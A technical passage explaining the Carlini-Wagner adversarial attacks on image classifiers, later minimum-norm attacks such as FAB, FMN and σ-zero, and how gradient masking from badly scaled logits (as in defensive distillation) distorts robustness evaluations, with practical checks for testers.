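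Neither explanation accounts for the targeted result, and the problem is clear from f5. As printed, f5 is undefined, because p_t is never more than 1 and so 2p_t − 2 is never positive. The first version has −log(2 − 2p_y), which is well defined, and the matching targeted formula is −log(2p_t), which equals the target's cross-entropy minus log 2. The printed f1 also needs correcting, because minimising it would raise the target's cross-entropy and push the image away from the target. Reversing its sign gives cross-entropy minus 1.

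The two repaired formulas differ only by a constant, so they have the same gradient and should give the same distances. The published distances, however, are 4.35 for f1 and 3.58 for f5. With 1,000 instances, chance is unlikely to explain a gap that large. Either at least one experiment must have used something other than the repaired formula, or the two equivalent formulas must have produced different rounding errors.

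In the untargeted test, f5 did well because it is f7 with a logsumexp in place of the maximum. Its formula, −log(2 − 2p_y), equals softplus(z_y − logsumexp_{i≠y} z_i) − log 2, where z denotes the logits and y the true class. f5 and f7 scored 1.11 and 1.13, respectively.

In *Reflecting on “Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks”*, Carlini (2022) admits that two equations in the list are wrong but doesn't identify them. He says that rescaling by a constant fixes them, and that he left the paper unchanged because he sees a paper as a record of its time. The code doesn't show which equations are wrong either. Its instructions (Carlini, 2016, *nn robust attacks*) describe the three finished attacks and list commands for training models and testing an attack, but none for repeating the comparison of seven losses.

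The mean of 3.47 for f6 is about twice the 1.76 that the published paper reports for the finished L2 attack on MNIST with random targets. Random restarts would explain only a small part of the difference. Perhaps the distances in the loss comparison are squared, since the attack minimises a squared distance and the square of 1.76 is 3.10, but the paper doesn't confirm this. If they are squared, the 25% gap between cross-entropy and the margin loss shrinks to about 12% once square roots are taken.

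The experiment supports computing the loss from logits, or from the logarithms of probabilities, rather than from the probabilities themselves. It gives much weaker evidence that the margin loss beats targeted cross-entropy in this attack, because f5 came within about 3% of f6.

### The L2 attack step by step

The L2 attack combines the margin loss with the change of variables:

1. Write every pixel as (tanh(w) + 1)/2, and start with the w that gives the original image.
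2. Choose a small value of c.
3. Use Adam to minimise the squared L2 distance plus c times the margin loss. Keep the closest image that the network assigns to the target class.
4. If the run found such an image, try a smaller c. If it didn't, try a larger one. Repeat step 3 from the start.
5. Repeat the search from random points near the original image.
6. Round every pixel to one of the 256 values that an image file can store, and check that the attack still succeeds.

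The change of variables makes black pixels slow to change. A completely black pixel would need a w of minus infinity, so Carlini (2016), in *l2_attack.py*, moves the extreme values inwards by less than a millionth before converting them. A black pixel then starts at a w of about −7.6. At the code's default setting, Adam typically changes w by no more than about 0.01 per step, so it needs more than 500 steps to bring w to −2, where the pixel is still only 0.018. Most pixels of an MNIST digit are black, and a run of 50 or 100 steps at this setting would hardly alter them.

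Plain gradient descent, gradient descent with momentum, and Adam found equally good solutions, but Adam found them nearly ten times faster. In 92% of cases, Adam came within 5% of its final result in the first 1,000 of 10,000 steps.

#### The search for c

If c is too small, the search stops before it reaches the target class. If c is too large, the first steps follow whichever direction lowers the loss fastest, regardless of distance, and the search may never return to a closer solution. The one-pixel example can't show this because it has only one direction. For f2 in the first version, the attack rarely succeeded with c below 1, worked about equally well from 1 to 100, and became less effective above 100.

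Carlini and Wagner therefore look for the smallest c for which the attack succeeds. They compared this c with the best one they could find for each image, and it gave a distance within 5% of the best in 70% of cases and within 30% in 98%.

Carlini's code starts with c at 0.001 and multiplies it by ten until a run succeeds. It then repeatedly tries the midpoint between the largest value that failed and the smallest that succeeded. The distances in the following example search are invented.

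| Run | c | Result | Distance found |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.001 | fails | – |
| 2 | 0.01 | fails | – |
| 3 | 0.1 | fails | – |
| 4 | 1 | fails | – |
| 5 | 10 | succeeds | 2.00 |
| 6 | 5.5 | succeeds | 1.80 |
| 7 | 3.25 | succeeds | 1.70 |
| 8 | 2.125 | fails | – |
| 9 | 2.6875 | succeeds | 1.65 |

The attack returns the image at distance 1.65. The first four runs only helped find the right order of magnitude for c, and the last four reduced the distance by 17.5%. Each run takes 10,000 steps, so the whole search takes 90,000 steps for one image and one target. A tester who knows roughly what c should be can start there and save several runs.

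#### Restarts and rounding

Carlini and Wagner restart the search from random points no further from the original image than the closest adversarial example found so far, to escape poor local solutions. This reduced the mean distance by 12%. The code in *l2_attack.py* has no random restarts, so running it unmodified will probably give somewhat larger distances than the full procedure.

The perturbations are small enough that rounding pixel values to whole brightness levels can change them substantially. One level is 1/255, or 0.0039. A CIFAR-10 picture has 3,072 colour values, and an L2 perturbation of 0.17 spread evenly over them changes each by 0.0031. That is more than half a level, so rounding would enlarge every change to a full level and raise the L2 distance to about 0.22. In real perturbations, which are uneven, rounding also removes any change smaller than half a level, or about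 0.002. When rounding makes an adversarial example fail, Carlini and Wagner repair it by changing one pixel value at a time. They count an attack as successful only if the rounded image is adversarial.

### The L0 and L-infinity versions

The number of changed pixels has no useful gradient, for the same reason that the yes-or-no measure of success has none. The L0 attack gets round this by calling the L2 attack again and again:

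1. Run the L2 attack with every pixel free to change.
2. For each pixel, multiply its change by the gradient of the loss at the adversarial image. The product estimates how much that pixel contributes to the attack.
3. Return the pixel with the smallest contribution to its original value and fix it there.
4. Run the L2 attack on the remaining pixels, starting from the previous solution, and go back to step 2. Stop when the attack fails.

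The attack uses the product of a pixel's change and the loss gradient at that pixel, because even a large change can contribute little if the loss hardly responds to it. When Carlini and Wagner instead fixed the pixel with the smallest change, the final perturbations contained 1.5 times as many pixels.

Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues had earlier built an L0 attack that worked in the opposite direction, starting with no pixels and adding them. Carlini and Wagner argue that removing pixels works better because a complete adversarial example shows which pixels are not needed, while starting with none requires guessing which will become useful. In the first version's MNIST tests, their attack changed 22.3 pixels on average, while the earlier one had changed 35.

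The gradient of the L-infinity distance involves only the pixel with the largest change. Suppose two pixels have changed by 0.50 and 0.49. The distance term reduces the first change and does nothing to the second, which the loss may increase to 0.51. On the next step, the distance term reduces only the second change, and the search can go back and forth without progress.

The L-infinity attack replaces the distance with a penalty on every change above a threshold τ:

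minimise c · f(x + δ) + sum_i max(δ_i − τ, 0)

With τ at 0.3, changes of 0.5, 0.45 and 0.1 incur penalties of 0.2, 0.15 and 0, so the search reduces both large changes at once. The threshold τ starts at 1. Whenever all the changes are below τ, the attack multiplies τ by 0.9 and continues from the current solution. It stops when it can't get all the changes below τ. Reaching 0.14, the mean distance on MNIST in the first version, takes 19 reductions. The 10% steps also limit the precision of the answer.

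On those MNIST images, the fast gradient sign method had a smaller mean distance, 0.12, but succeeded on only 62% of them, while the L-infinity attack succeeded on all. As with f2, a low mean can result from failing on the hard cases.

Ecosyste.ms' *carlini/nn_robust_attacks issues and pull requests* lists user reports about the released code, including one that the L0 attack is implemented incorrectly and another that the L-infinity attack always fails under one setting. The report titles alone don't establish that the code is wrong, but they are a good reason to try it first on an ordinary network, where the attack should succeed every time.

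### Confidence and transfer between models

With κ = 0, the attack ends at the boundary between the target class and the highest-scoring other class. A second network trained for the same task has its boundary in a slightly different place, so it may well classify the image correctly. Raising κ pushes the search further into the target class. In the one-pixel example, κ = 4 moves the end point from 2 to 4, because the target logit must now exceed the highest other logit by 4.

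Carlini and Wagner used the confidence parameter κ to study transfer, in which an adversarial example made for one network also fools another. They attacked one MNIST network at increasing values of κ and counted how many of the resulting images fooled a second. Between two ordinary networks, transfer was nearly complete at a κ of about 20. When the second network was trained with defensive distillation, transfer required a κ of about 40.

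The transfer experiment shows that distillation would be vulnerable even if it made every gradient useless. An attacker could train an ordinary network, attack it with a high κ and use the resulting images against the distilled network. Carlini and Wagner therefore ask anyone who proposes a defence to show that it also stops high-confidence examples from transferring.

The values 20 and 40 don't necessarily carry over to other models, because the effect of κ depends on the scale of the logits. A minimum-norm test measures the smallest perturbation that changes the classification, which comes from κ = 0. Reporting distances from a run with a high κ, such as 20, makes the model look more robust than it is.

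### Distances and cost

DeepFool, which Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard introduced in 2015, was the strongest untargeted L2 attack available for comparison. It treats the network as linear around the current image, moves the image to the nearest class boundary under that approximation, and repeats until the classification changes. The published Carlini-Wagner paper compares DeepFool with its own L2 attack on the easiest target for each image, which is the closest equivalent of an untargeted attack.

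| Data set | L2 attack, mean distance | DeepFool, mean distance |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 1.36 | 2.11 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.17 | 0.85 |
| ImageNet | 0.32 | 0.91 |

Both attacks succeeded on every image, so differences in success rate don't distort the means. A test with DeepFool alone would have overstated the distance by 55% on MNIST and by a factor of five on CIFAR-10. One likely reason is that DeepFool stops at the first misclassified point it finds and doesn't search for a closer one.

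These gains can't be credited to the margin loss alone, because DeepFool also works with gaps between logits. The first version's comparison with the method of Szegedy and colleagues, which uses cross-entropy, doesn't isolate the effect of the loss either. On CIFAR-10 the mean distance fell by a factor of ten, from 3.13 to 0.31, but the optimiser, the treatment of pixel limits and the number of steps changed along with the loss. When Carlini and Wagner changed only the loss, on MNIST, the mean distances for losses that always succeeded differed by at most a factor of 1.8.

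Carlini and Wagner report in the published paper that their L2 and L-infinity attacks were usually 10 to 100 times slower than earlier ones, though none took longer than a few minutes per image. They gave no exact times because some of the programs ran many attacks in parallel and others didn't.

In his 2022 essay, Carlini calls the attack too complicated. He writes that Adam, the 10,000 steps, the binary search and the tanh variable each improved the results by about 5%, but together made the attack slow and hard to understand. He considers PGD better because it is simpler, and thinks it deserved to become the standard method.

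Software libraries often shorten the attack to save time, sometimes drastically. Perceptron, a library for robustness tests, tries five values of c by default with 1,000 steps for each, or 5,000 steps per image. Torchattacks, a collection of attacks for the PyTorch framework, omits the search for c because it takes too long, and runs 50 steps at c = 1. Carlini's code runs 90,000 steps per image, so two papers can both report a "C&W attack" when one used 1,800 times as many steps as the other. The distances they report are hard to interpret unless the papers also state the number of steps and how c was chosen.

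### Attacks that avoid the search on c

Most of the 90,000 steps come from repeating the whole attack for different values of c. Later minimum-norm attacks control the distance directly, so they need only one run.

Rony, Hafemann and colleagues took this approach for L2 in *Decoupling Direction and Norm for Efficient Gradient-Based L2 Adversarial Attacks and Defenses* (2018). Their attack, DDN, uses the gradient only to choose a direction. It sets the perturbation's length separately, shortening it by a few percent after a step that causes an error and lengthening it by a few percent otherwise. They reported distances comparable to the best attacks of the time with as few as 100 steps. DDN follows the gradient of cross-entropy, so its results are further evidence that cross-entropy can guide a minimum-norm attack well. Because DDN discards the gradient's size, it avoids a problem in Carlini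 and Wagner's formula, where a loss that is too large or too small upsets the balance with the distance term.

#### FAB

The fast adaptive boundary attack, or FAB, builds on DeepFool's idea. Croce and Hein introduced it in *Minimally Distorted Adversarial Examples with a Fast Adaptive Boundary Attack* (2019), and it later became one of the four attacks in AutoAttack. Each step works as follows:

1. Compute the gap between the logits of the original class and each other class, together with the gradient of that gap.
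2. Treat the gaps as linear, and find the class whose boundary is nearest.
3. Find the closest point on that boundary to the current image, and the closest point to the original image, keeping all pixels valid.
4. Move to a mixture of the two points, slightly past the estimated boundary.
5. If the new image is an adversarial example, record its distance and move part of the way back towards the original.

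In the one-pixel example, the gap is 4 and its slope is 2, so the estimated boundary is at 4/2 = 2, which is exactly right. The calculation does not use a constant c. Doubling all the logits would double both the gap and the slope, leaving the estimate unchanged. On a real network the boundary is curved, so the estimate is approximate and FAB repeats the calculation. FAB's main improvement on DeepFool is the pull towards the original image in steps 4 and 5, which lets the attack keep shortening the perturbation after it first succeeds.

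A tester can also use FAB in a fixed-budget test, by comparing the distances it finds with epsilon.

The untargeted version needs a gradient for every class at each step, which takes a lot of computation with 1,000 classes. A targeted version considers one class at a time. A tester can restrict it to the few classes with the highest logits, but this carries the same risk as in Le and colleagues' search.

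#### FMN

FMN, introduced by Pintor, Roli and colleagues in *Fast Minimum-norm Adversarial Attacks through Adaptive Norm Constraints* (2021), stays closer to PGD. It takes ordinary gradient steps on the margin loss and projects the result back to within a budget epsilon, adjusting epsilon as it runs. Until it finds an adversarial example, it estimates the budget it needs by dividing the logit gap by the size of the gap's gradient, much as FAB does. Once it has found one, it lowers epsilon after every success and raises it after every failure.

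Suppose FMN has an adversarial example at distance 2.00 and is changing its distance limit, epsilon, by 5% at a time. It lowers epsilon to 1.90 and takes a step within the new limit. If the network now classifies the image correctly, epsilon rises to 1.995, still below the best distance so far. The adjustments and the gradient steps both shrink during the run, so the attack settles near the boundary. The same procedure works for L0, L2 and L-infinity, with a different projection for each.

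FMN differs from Carlini and Wagner's attack mainly in how much work is lost when a parameter is unsuitable. With an unsuitable c, the original attack runs for 10,000 steps and then starts again from the beginning. FMN corrects an unsuitable epsilon on the next step and keeps its progress. A single FMN run can still end at a poor local solution, so random restarts remain useful.

#### A newer attack for L0

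The L0 version of the original attack was particularly laborious, since it ran a complete L2 attack for every round of removals. Cinà, Villani and colleagues proposed a replacement, *σ-zero*, in 2024. It substitutes a smooth formula for the count of changed pixels:

sum_i δ_i² / (δ_i² + σ)

Each term is close to 1 for a large change and close to 0 for a small one. With σ = 0.001, a change of 0.1 counts as 0.91 and a change of 0.001 counts as 0.001. The sum therefore approximates the number of changed values, and the attack can follow its gradient. σ-zero adds this sum, divided by the number of values, to a margin loss that is constant once the model misclassifies the input. After each step, it also sets changes below a threshold to zero, raising the threshold while the attack is succeeding and lowering it while the attack is failing.

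FAB, FMN and σ-zero are all still guided by a gap between logits, but they replace the original attack's slow search. The original L2 attack is now mainly useful as a slow check on a small sample of images. If its 90,000 steps find much smaller perturbations than a faster attack did, the faster attack was not finding the closest adversarial examples, and its distances overstate the model's robustness.

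## Checking whether the gradient has vanished

All the attacks described so far depend on gradients. If the computed gradient is zero, the attack has no direction to move in and fails, even when an adversarial example is very close to the input. Gradient masking means that a model's gradients are useless to an attack even though adversarial examples exist. One common cause is large logits, which are fairly easy to detect and correct.

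### Defensive distillation

Defensive distillation, which Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues proposed, is the best-known example. Ordinary distillation trains a small network to imitate a larger one. The defensive version uses two networks of the same size and adds a constant T, the temperature, to the softmax:

p_i = exp(z_i / T) / sum_j exp(z_j / T)

At T = 1 this is the usual softmax, and a higher temperature makes the probabilities more even. The defence has four steps:

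1. Train a first network, the teacher, at a high temperature such as 100.
2. Run the teacher on the training images at the same temperature and record its probabilities. For a handwritten seven, these might be 80% for "seven" and 20% for "one".
3. Train a second network on these probabilities instead of the plain labels, again at the high temperature.
4. Set the temperature back to 1 whenever the second network classifies a new image.

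The recorded probabilities were meant to keep the second network from fitting the training images too closely. But the change of temperature in step 4 has a side effect. At a temperature of 100, the logits 5, 3, 2 and 0 give the first class a probability of only 0.256. To reach the 0.839 that these logits give at T = 1, the network must learn to produce 500, 300, 200 and 0. It still produces such large logits in use, when they are no longer divided by 100. On MNIST, Carlini and Wagner added up the absolute values of each image's logits and found an average total of 5.8 for an ordinary network and 482 for one distilled at T = 100.

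Attacks failed more often as the distillation temperature T rose. In the original tests on MNIST, the L0 attack that adds pixels one step at a time succeeded on 91% of images at T = 1, on 24% at T = 5 and on 0.5% at T = 100. *On the Effectiveness of Defensive Distillation* (Papernot and McDaniel, 2016) reported that the defence also worked against the fast gradient sign method.

Carlini and Wagner trained networks on MNIST at temperatures from 1 to 100 and measured the mean L2 distance from an image to an adversarial example classified as a random target class. Their own attacks always succeeded, and the correlation between temperature and distance was −0.05. A higher temperature therefore made the older attack fail without moving the adversarial examples further from the original images.

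Distillation did not leave the distances unchanged, however:

| Data set | Mean L2 distance, ordinary network | Mean L2 distance, distilled network | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 1.76 | 2.2 | 25% |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.33 | 0.60 | 82% |

Carlini and Wagner conclude that distillation "added almost no value". That is fair for practical security, since a perturbation of 0.60 spread evenly over a CIFAR-10 picture changes each colour value by less than three of its 256 levels. But the measured 82% rise in perturbation size is not negligible. The temperature experiment can't explain it, because it covered only MNIST. Training on the teacher's probabilities may give some benefit at any temperature, or the two networks may have turned out differently by chance.

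### Following the weights until they reach zero

The four-class example from earlier shows how large logits stop an attack. Untargeted cross-entropy gives each wrong class i the weight p_i and the true class y the weight p_y − 1. The table shows these weights computed in 32-bit arithmetic, the usual choice for neural networks, with the logits multiplied by 10 and by 100.

| Loss | Logits | Class 1 (true) | Class 2 | Class 3 | Class 4 |
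|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 5, 3, 2, 0 | −0.161 | 0.114 | 0.042 | 0.006 |
| Cross-entropy | 50, 30, 20, 0 | 0 | 2 × 10⁻⁹ | 9 × 10⁻¹⁴ | 2 × 10⁻²² |
| Cross-entropy | 500, 300, 200, 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Margin loss | any of the three | −1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

In the second row, the true class has a probability of about 0.999999998. A 32-bit number has about seven significant digits, so the computer stores this probability as exactly 1, and p_y − 1 becomes zero. The other probabilities stay nonzero because 32-bit arithmetic can store numbers as small as about 10⁻⁴⁵. In the third row, the largest of them is about 10⁻⁸⁷, so they all become zero.

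The second row shows a partial failure, which is harder to notice. PGD with an L-infinity budget still moves every pixel by a full step, but it now follows only the gradient of the rival's logit and leaves out how the pixels affect the true class. In exact arithmetic, the weights on the two logits' gradients would be almost equal and opposite, as they are in the margin loss.

A tester can work out from the rounding rules when each failure begins. What matters is the lead, the true class's logit minus its rival's:

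| Arithmetic | Lead at which the true class's weight becomes zero | Lead at which all weights become zero |
|---|---|---|
| 16-bit | about 8 | about 17 |
| 32-bit | about 17 | about 104 |
| 64-bit | about 37 | about 745 |

Some processors replace the smallest numbers with zero, which lowers the threshold from 104 to about 87. Using 64-bit arithmetic helps, but it isn't always enough. With the logits 500, 300, 200 and 0, the lead is 200, so a 64-bit computation recovers the wrong classes' weights but still loses the true class's weight. Using 16-bit arithmetic, which Croce and Hein mention as a recent proposal, makes the problem appear in much less confident networks.

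### Why targeted attacks failed too

Untargeted cross-entropy is almost flat when the network is confident in the true class, so its gradient is tiny. Rounding then reduces that gradient to zero.

With cross-entropy, large logits make the gradient vanish in an untargeted attack, but they should not in a targeted one. Suppose the target is the fourth class and the logits are 500, 300, 200 and 0. The target's probability is practically zero, so its weight, p_t − 1, is practically −1. The first class has a weight of practically 1, and the other two have weights of practically zero. The targeted margin loss has weights of −1, 1, and zero for the same classes, so enlarging the logits makes targeted cross-entropy more like the margin loss at the start of an attack.

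Yet the targeted method of Szegedy and colleagues also failed on distilled networks. Carlini and Wagner attribute this to a gradient too small for 32-bit arithmetic. That is true for the target's probability, but not for its logarithm, which cross-entropy uses. The most likely explanation is that the program computed the probability first and then took the logarithm. In the example, the target's probability is exp(−500), which the computer stores as zero. At zero, the logarithm is minus infinity and its slope is infinite. The chain rule multiplies that slope by the slope of the probability, which is zero. The result is undefined, or zero if the program adds a small constant to avoid taking the logarithm of zero.

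The remedy is to compute the loss directly from the logits:

cross-entropy of t = m + log( sum_j exp(z_j − m) ) − z_t, where m is the largest logit

The formula subtracts m first because exp(500) is too large for a 32-bit floating-point number. With the example's logits, it gives 500 + log(1) − 0 = 500, and the gradient is correct. Library functions that accept logits usually work this way, so a tester should pass them logits, not probabilities.

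This formula does not fix the untargeted loss, which is flat even when computed accurately. The simplest fix for that loss is to divide the logits by a positive constant before the softmax, during the attack only. This doesn't change the order of the logits, so an image that fools the rescaled network also fools the original.

Carlini and Wagner report that Szegedy's method works on distilled networks if its loss is changed to either the margin loss or cross-entropy on logits divided by T. The defeat of distillation is therefore good evidence that the margin loss keeps working without adjustment when the logits are very large, but weak evidence that it guides an attack better than cross-entropy does.

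Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Defensive Distillation is Not Robust to Adversarial Examples*, had already repaired the pixel-adding attack by dividing the logits by T before taking the gradient of the softmax outputs. They also simplified the rule for choosing the next pixel. On a network distilled at T = 100, the success rate rose from 0.45% to 96.4%, with 36.4 pixels changed on average. On an ordinary network, the same modified attack succeeded on 86% of images and changed 45 pixels. They concede that the comparison is not entirely fair because they tuned the attack to distilled networks, but it provides no evidence that distillation made the network safer.

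Using the logits is not enough. The original version of the pixel-adding attack used them and also failed against distillation, for a different reason. It compared a pixel's effect on the target's logit with its combined effect on all the other logits. If a pixel raised the target's logit by 10 but raised the least likely class's by 15, the attack skipped the pixel, even though the least likely class had no chance of being predicted. Distillation enlarges such irrelevant differences along with all the others. The margin loss avoids this problem because it depends only on the target's logit and the highest logit among the other classes.

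The fast gradient sign method failed on distilled networks because of zero gradients, as expected, but it kept failing after Carlini and Wagner divided the logits by T. They say they cannot explain this. Their own L-infinity attack succeeded on every image against the same kind of network, with a mean distance of 0.18 on MNIST, compared with 0.16 without distillation. Failure after the division therefore does not prove that a network is robust, especially when the attack takes a single step.

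*Threat of Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning in Computer Vision*, a 2018 survey, notes that defensive distillation can count as gradient masking. It also mentions a later version that Papernot and McDaniel designed to remove numerical instabilities in the original.

### Why the margin loss still depends on scale

Multiplying the logits by 100 leaves the margin weights at −1 and 1, but it multiplies the loss and its pixel gradient by 100. This doesn't affect PGD with an L-infinity budget, which discards the size of the gradient, but it does affect Carlini and Wagner's minimum-norm attack, which adds the loss to a distance. In the earlier one-pixel example, the attack reached the boundary at c = 2. If all logits were 100 times as large, it would reach the boundary at c = 0.02. An implementation that searches over c can find this value, unlike one that keeps c fixed.

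Croce and Hein point out that extreme scaling could make even the margin's gradient vanish. Suppose a network's last layer multiplied all the logits by 10⁻⁴⁰. The predictions would not change, because a 32-bit computation can still distinguish 5 × 10⁻⁴⁰ from 3 × 10⁻⁴⁰. But a pixel gradient of 10⁻⁶ would become 10⁻⁴⁶, which rounds to zero. Someone could build such a network on purpose, though probably not by accident.

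Croce and Hein therefore looked for a loss that stays the same, as the decision does, when someone adds a constant to every logit or multiplies them all by a positive number. The margin loss already ignores an added constant, because it is a difference. Dividing it by a second difference cancels the multiplier as well:

DLR loss = ( max_{i≠y} z_i − z_y ) / ( z_(1) − z_(3) )

Here z_(1) is the highest logit and z_(3) the third highest. DLR stands for "difference of logits ratio", and the attacker maximises it. It lies between −1 and 0 while the answer is correct and is positive once the answer is wrong. For the logits 5, 3, 2 and 0, it is (3 − 5)/(5 − 2) = −2/3. Multiplying the logits by 10 or 100 leaves it at −2/3, because the numerator and denominator grow by the same factor. The pixel gradient stays the same too, because the weights on the logits' gradients shrink by the same factor by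 which those gradients grow.

The division can misdirect the attack. Differentiating the DLR loss at logits of 5, 3, 2 and 0 gives weights of −0.11, 0.33, −0.22 and 0. An attacker using this loss pushes the third class's logit down twice as hard as the true class's, because widening the denominator also brings a negative ratio closer to zero. Croce and Hein intended the loss to favour images on which the top two classes are close together and well ahead of the third. But with logits of 5, 3, 2.9 and 0, the weights are −0.02, 0.48, −0.45 and 0. The attack then works mostly on separating two wrong classes, which doesn't in itself cause an error, and it suppresses a class that might have been easier to reach.

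The DLR loss needs at least three classes, since it uses the third-highest logit. If it used the second-highest instead, the numerator and denominator would be the same gap with opposite signs for every correctly classified image, so the ratio would always be −1 and its gradient would be zero. With two classes, cross-entropy on divided logits is an adequate substitute, since its gradient points in the same direction as the margin's.

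Croce and Hein also give a targeted form:

targeted DLR loss = ( z_t − z_y ) / ( z_(1) − (z_(3) + z_(4))/2 )

The average in the denominator prevents a similar fault. If the target is the third class in the example, dividing by z_(1) − z_(3) would give (2 − 5)/(5 − 2) = −1, and the ratio would stay at −1 as long as the classes kept their order. With the average, the ratio is (2 − 5)/(5 − 1) = −0.75, and it changes as the target's logit rises. The targeted form needs at least four classes.

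### How much the scale changes measured robustness

Croce and Hein showed this problem on a CIFAR-10 network that Atzmon and colleagues had trained to resist attacks. They ran 100 steps of PGD on the cross-entropy loss with an L-infinity budget of 0.031, dividing the logits by 1, 10, 100 or 1,000. Without division, almost every entry of the gradient was zero and the attack had little effect. Dividing the logits restored the gradient and gave a much lower robust accuracy.

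They also compared losses on this network without dividing the logits. They tested each loss in seven runs, which differed in step size and in the use of momentum (carrying over part of the previous step).

| Loss | Robust accuracy over the seven runs |
|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 78.94% in every run |
| Margin loss | about 40% to 42% |
| DLR loss | about 44% to 57% |

The network was 81.30% accurate on unaltered images, so the cross-entropy attack found almost no adversarial examples. It overstated robust accuracy by nearly 39 percentage points compared with the best margin run. Identical figures at different step sizes are also a warning sign, because changing the step size normally changes the result at least slightly. The developers had reported 43.17%, so they had evidently not relied on such an attack. The margin loss also did better here than the DLR loss, even though the DLR loss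 was designed for badly scaled logits.

#### Logits that are too small

Logits can also be too small. Geometry-aware instance-reweighted adversarial training (GAIRAT) gives more weight to images near a class boundary. In *Evaluating the Robustness of Geometry-Aware Instance-Reweighted Adversarial Training*, Hitaj, Masi and colleagues (2021) attacked GAIRAT networks with PGD after multiplying the logits by 10. They did the same to networks trained with standard adversarial training and with a milder variant called friendly adversarial training.

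| Training method | Robust accuracy, 20-step PGD, as reported | Robust accuracy with logits multiplied by 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Standard adversarial training | 46.73% | 52.61% |
| Friendly adversarial training | 46.79% | 68.63% |
| GAIRAT | 53.76% | 43.89% |

GAIRAT went from being the most robust of the three to slightly below the others' unscaled figures. A stronger attack, with 40 steps and five random starts, gave a similar drop, from 50.32% to 43.27%. Running PGD for 200 small steps had hardly changed the original result, so a longer attack alone had not exposed the weakness. The reported figures come from the methods' own papers, and Hitaj and colleagues retrained the GAIRAT network, so small differences mean little. But they also tried multipliers from 0.01 to 100, and found that 10 was the most damaging for GAIRAT and 1 for the other two.

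Hitaj and colleagues say that multiplication restores a vanished gradient, and cite the experiment on Atzmon's network in support. But that experiment divided the logits, so it is evidence for the opposite. A more likely explanation is that cross-entropy spreads its upward push more widely when the logits are close together. With the logits 0.5, 0.3, 0.2 and 0, the closest rival receives only 38% of the push. Multiplying by 10 gives 5, 3, 2 and 0, and raises the rival's share to 71%. GAIRAT gives little weight to images far from a boundary, so its training does less to make the network confident, and the network may well produce small logits.

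If this explanation is right, PGD with the margin loss should find much the same weakness without searching for a multiplier. Hitaj and colleagues did not test this, and they left the DLR loss and AutoAttack for later work.

A tester shouldn't divide the logits by an enormous number as a precaution, because as the divisor grows, all the probabilities approach 1/K for K classes, and the attack pushes equally towards every wrong class. Cross-entropy works best between the scale at which its weights round to zero and the scale at which they become uniform.

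#### Scale invariance is not enough

Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Scale-Invariant Adversarial Attack for Evaluating and Enhancing Adversarial Defenses*, multiplied one network's logits by factors from 0.001 to 1,000 and found that its accuracy under ordinary PGD changed markedly. Their attack, SI-PGD, keeps cross-entropy but replaces the logits. A network's last layer usually computes each logit from the image's feature vector and the class's weight vector, so the logit depends on the lengths of both vectors and the angle between them. SI-PGD uses only the cosine of that angle, multiplied by a fixed constant.

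A cosine lies between −1 and 1, so with the constant of 15 used in their experiments, no lead can exceed 30. This is well below 104, the lead at which all the weights vanish in 32-bit arithmetic, though the true class's weight can still round to zero.

One comparison used four losses to attack seven CIFAR-10 networks trained to resist attacks, with 20 steps and a perturbation budget of 8 on the 0-to-255 scale. Replacing cross-entropy with the margin loss lowered the measured robust accuracy by 1.3 to 3.9 percentage points. SI-PGD lowered it by only another 0.2 to 1.2 points, and by at most 0.9 with five random starts. On every network, the measured robust accuracy was 1.6 to 2.5 points higher with the DLR loss than with the margin loss. The networks were not chosen for badly scaled logits, so invariance to scale made little difference. The DLR loss's extra push on the third class may have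 made it weaker.

Another of their comparisons shows how a change of scale can be mistaken for a better defence. They combined TRADES, a popular form of adversarial training, with an existing technique that replaces the logits with cosines during training.

| Attack on CIFAR-10 | TRADES | TRADES with cosines |
|---|---|---|
| PGD with cross-entropy | 55.23% | 61.45% |
| PGD with the margin loss | 52.67% | 52.08% |
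| AutoAttack | 50.06% | 49.86% |

Testing only with cross-entropy would have shown an improvement of six percentage points, but the other two attacks showed none. Xu and colleagues suggest that the rescaled logits weakened PGD. Their own defence, which adds a cosine term to the training loss, shows a milder form of the same pattern, gaining 3.5 points over TRADES under PGD with cross-entropy but 0.5 under AutoAttack.

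### The checks to run

These checks take little computation compared with a full attack, so it makes sense to run them before trusting any result obtained with cross-entropy.

1. **Measure the logits.** Find out whether the model returns logits or probabilities, and go back to the logits if it returns probabilities. For each correctly classified image, compute the true class's lead over its rival. In 32-bit arithmetic, leads above 17 mean that untargeted cross-entropy has lost the true class's weight, and leads near 100 mean that it has lost everything. Leads well below 1 suggest that the attack is spreading its push too widely.
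2. **Count the zeros in the gradient.** Compute the gradient of the attack's loss with respect to the pixels of correctly classified images, and record the share of entries that are exactly zero. If nearly all are zero, the attack has not tested the model. A low share is less informative, because the gradient can be non-zero everywhere after the true class's weight has disappeared.
3. **Repeat the attack on rescaled logits.** Divide the logits by 10, 100 and 1,000, and also multiply them by 10, keeping the steps and starting points the same. An image counts as robust only if it survives every run, since an adversarial example found at one scale is valid at all of them.
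4. **Repeat it with the margin loss.** If this run gives a much lower robust accuracy than cross-entropy at the original scale, check whether rescaling closes the difference. If it does, the scale was the cause. If it doesn't, cross-entropy may be leading the search towards the wrong images.

If the gradient is still zero with the margin loss at every reasonable scale, the cause is inside the network, often a step with no useful derivative, and changing the loss will not fix it.

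## Choosing a loss when the perturbation size is fixed

PGD can maximise any loss, so the simplest fixed-budget version of a Carlini-Wagner attack is PGD with the margin loss in place of cross-entropy. Many papers call this combination "CW", although it shares only the loss with the original attack.

| | Original attack | PGD with the margin loss |
|---|---|---|
| What keeps the perturbation small | a distance term, balanced by c | projection back to the budget after every step |
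| What keeps pixels valid | the tanh variable | clipping |
| Usual effort | up to 90,000 steps per image | 20 to 100 steps per run |
| Result | mean distance | robust accuracy |

As with the original attack, papers use the name "CW" for different searches. *Fast and Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with Minimum-Margin Attack* (Gao, Wang and colleagues, 2022) uses it for twenty steps of PGD with the margin loss. *Imbalanced Gradients* (Ma, Huang and colleagues, 2020) uses it for an L-infinity version of the attack, which left one CIFAR-10 defence with a robust accuracy of 69.56%. On the same defence and budget, Croce and Hein measured between 49% and 56% using PGD with the margin loss, depending on the step size.

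### Auto-PGD

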